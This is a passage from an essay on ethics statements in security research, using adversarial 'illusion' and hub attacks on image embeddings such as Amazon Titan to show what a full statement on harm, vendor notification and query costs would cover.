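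These percentages may not carry over to research on embeddings. A hacking agent is a finished tool that can be used against someone else's network, while an illusion is a single altered picture made for one target. The agents mostly automated known attacks, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, so whether to tell a vendor was rarely an issue. The Titan experiment, however, exposed a weakness in a named product. Some scoring criteria, such as those on model safeguards, would also rarely apply to an encoder.

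Advice for defenders may be more common in embedding research, because researchers who publish attacks in adversarial machine learning often test countermeasures. Zhang, Jha and colleagues did so, as did Zhang, Suya and colleagues. But they then showed how to get round several of them, so a high score on this point would not mean that a reader knows how to defend against the attacks.

Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of adversarial machine-learning papers. The closest is a 2022 study of NeurIPS impact statements, which Happe and Cito cite as finding that a norm alone does not make researchers deal with harm. Someone could apply most of the eleven points to a few hundred attack papers with little change, which would be more informative than extrapolating from papers on hacking agents.

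### Marking the two statements

The illusions paper appeared in August 2024, before USENIX required any ethics section, so its authors broke no rule. The hub paper may also have come under different rules. Comparing both papers with the 2026 USENIX questions can still show what a statement of purpose leaves out.

| Item | Illusions statement | Hub statement | Relevant material elsewhere in the papers |
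|---|---|---|---|
| Separate titled section | Yes | Yes | |
| Affected parties | None named | None named | Both describe systems at risk; the hub paper names music, retail and social media |
| Benefits | Stronger embeddings, research on defences | Awareness, effective defences | |
| Harm from the experiments | Missing | Missing | The number and price of the queries to Titan |
| Harm from publication | Missing | A general mention of "threats" | Both describe possible misuse |
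| Reducing harm, and what remains | Missing | Missing | Both test defences and report their limits |
| Telling the vendor | Missing | Missing | None |
| Reasons for doing and publishing the research | Purpose only | Purpose only | None |

Zhang, Jha and colleagues and Zhang, Suya and colleagues include much of the material missing from their ethics sections elsewhere in their papers. They describe in some detail who might use the attacks and how, but in the sections that argue for the importance of the research. An attack looks more important if it could hide dangerous pictures from a filter, but publishing it is also riskier for the same reason. Authors who use a harm to motivate their research should also count it in the ethics section.

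The last two rows would have taken more work. The authors would have had to contact the companies, or explain why they did not, and then say why the benefits of publishing outweighed the harms they described.

### A full statement for the Titan attack

The ethics statement should list Amazon first among the affected parties, then the businesses that use Titan to search or screen pictures and the people who use those businesses' websites. Those users may see a harmful picture that a filter missed, or lose an account because an altered picture caused a false alarm. The list should also include other sellers of embeddings, developers who use open encoders, and the researchers, who might face a complaint from Amazon. It should include attackers too, because they benefit from publication. Only 17 of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit listed adversaries as an affected party.

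*Effects of the experiment.* USENIX asks authors who test a live service to consider its costs, the risk to other customers and less intrusive alternatives. At the average number of queries per picture, running the two attacks on 50 pictures each would have taken about 1.9 million queries, for which Amazon would have charged about $117. If those averages leave out failed attempts, and every failure ran to the limit of 100,000 queries, the total was about 7.1 million queries and $426. Either way, the team paid for what it used, and requesting a vector does not alter the encoder or anyone's stored data.

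The authors could also have mentioned the precautions in their design. They tested the method on open encoders first, used 50 pictures for Titan instead of the 100 they used elsewhere, and stopped each search once it succeeded, which reduced the load on Amazon and the bill. A full statement would also cover whether Amazon's terms of service allowed the test and, if not, why the team went ahead.

When discussing the effects of publication, the authors should report that the hybrid attack worked on 42% of the pictures and that each success cost a few dollars. They should name the likely misuse, such as getting a prohibited picture past a filter, and say how uncertain it is that anyone would try it. The benefits are that customers learn not to rely on a single match and that other researchers can test defences. These are more specific than "more robust embeddings", so a reviewer can judge how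 likely they are.

*Reducing harm.* The statement should list whom the team notified, when, and how they responded, and should say so if Amazon did not reply. It should explain that the team withheld the program for attacking Titan, and admit that this protects Amazon very little. It can advise customers to add a second check, but should not present JPEG compression as a remedy, since the team's own adapted illusions survive it. Some harm will remain because no vendor has a fix and old copies of open encoders will stay vulnerable.

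*The decision.* Suppose that the team had given Amazon 90 days' notice. Its reasoning could then read like this:

> We tested Titan because results on open encoders could not show whether a closed commercial one has the same weakness. We are publishing the method because nobody has a fix, and outside researchers need the attack to test one. Publication will help some attackers before a defence exists. We accept this because the method for open encoders is already public, and because we know of no customer that uses Titan as its only safety filter. If there is such a customer, our advice may reach it too late.

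A reviewer might disagree with this and argue that the team should have asked Amazon about customers who rely on a single filter, or waited longer. The reviewer can make that argument because the team stated an assumption that others can check. USENIX also asks authors to say so when different principles lead to different answers. Here, the customers' right to know about the weakness supports announcing it at once, while reducing harm supports waiting until they can prepare.

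All of this fits on one page if the authors refer to their results instead of repeating them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) offers more help with identifying the affected parties.

### Signs of a weak statement

The most common weakness in an ethics statement is probably that it gives the work's purpose instead of its consequences. A reviewer can test for this by crossing out every sentence about what the authors intend or hope. This would remove the illusions paper's entire statement and leave only the hub paper's remark that the work investigates a vulnerability.

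Authors also often write that an attack "motivates defences". The claim deserves some credit if they tested a defence or released something that helps others test one, as both embedding teams did. Otherwise it is a prediction about what others will do, and the reviewer should ask which defence the authors tried and what a defender could do with the paper as soon as it is published.

"We will notify affected vendors" is another warning sign. Without a name and a date, nobody can tell whether the authors have started, and a vendor that hears about the attack a week before the conference can do little about it. IEEE's rules set a reasonable minimum by requiring authors who have not yet told the vendor to explain why in the submission and describe their plan.

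Some ethics statements don't address whether publication is safe, which is the question that matters. "We ran all experiments on our own computers" shows only that the experiments were safe. Happe and Cito found this pattern throughout their audit, where nine in ten papers included safeguards for the laboratory but far fewer included specific ones for the public.

USENIX does not accept approval from a university's ethics board as a substitute for ethical analysis, because such boards are not expected to know computer security well. It also does not accept the argument that earlier authors did the same. For example, an earlier team may have queried a commercial embedding when nobody knew whether the attack would work, and a later team that repeats the test learns less from it.

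A reviewer should also be suspicious of a conclusion that no harm remains. That would be credible for a software flaw that every user has patched, but not for illusions.

Most of these faults are reasons to question the authors before deciding whether to reject the paper. At conferences with an ethics committee, a reviewer flags the paper, one or two committee members question the authors through the submission website, and the committee advises the chairs, who decide. The reviewer's explanation is more useful than a grade. Hantke and colleagues asked 20 researchers to rate possible items on review forms from 1 to 5. Free-text comments to the committee averaged 4.55, while a numerical ethics score averaged 2.55. A reviewer of the Titan attack might write, "The authors do not say whether Amazon knows", and the committee could then ask them.

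### Do the statements become a formality?

Many researchers think ethics statements are often written only to satisfy the rules, and there is some evidence for this. Two of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed admitted to copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A former conference chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Another senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. Happe and Cito also expect the gap they found to persist under the new rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a harm without doing anything about it.

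However, more than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them think about their work. One reason to make it compulsory is that the papers with the worst problems tend to come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them, and who would skip an optional section. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping it compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions, and using the four USENIX questions as a short checklist to decide who is exempt. An author who has found an easy way to fool a commercial embedding could not honestly claim the exemption.

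The interviews don't show how common either experience is, since the 20 participants were volunteers and may care more about ethics than most, or whether any statement has prevented harm. The case for compulsory statements is therefore modest. They take up a page and sometimes make authors notice a problem.

The objection is right about general statements, which anyone can copy, but it applies much less to specific ones. A language model can write fluently about raising awareness, but it cannot supply the date Amazon received the report unless somebody sent one. Reviewers can make statements harder to fake by asking for facts such as who was warned, how many queries went to the live service, which files the authors withheld and what harm they expect to remain. Happe and Cito similarly want the rules to include direct questions about disclosure and help for defenders.

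Even a good statement comes late if the authors write it just before the deadline. An ethics committee sees the work only after the experiments are over, when it can still delay publication but can't undo a test on a live service. Some junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult a committee earlier. Senior members doubted that committees had the time, and two recalled that a previous advice service had closed for lack of interest. Authors can do much of this early review themselves by drafting the statement before the first query. For the Titan attack, a first draft would have had to name Amazon as an affected party, leaving plenty of time to decide when to contact the company.
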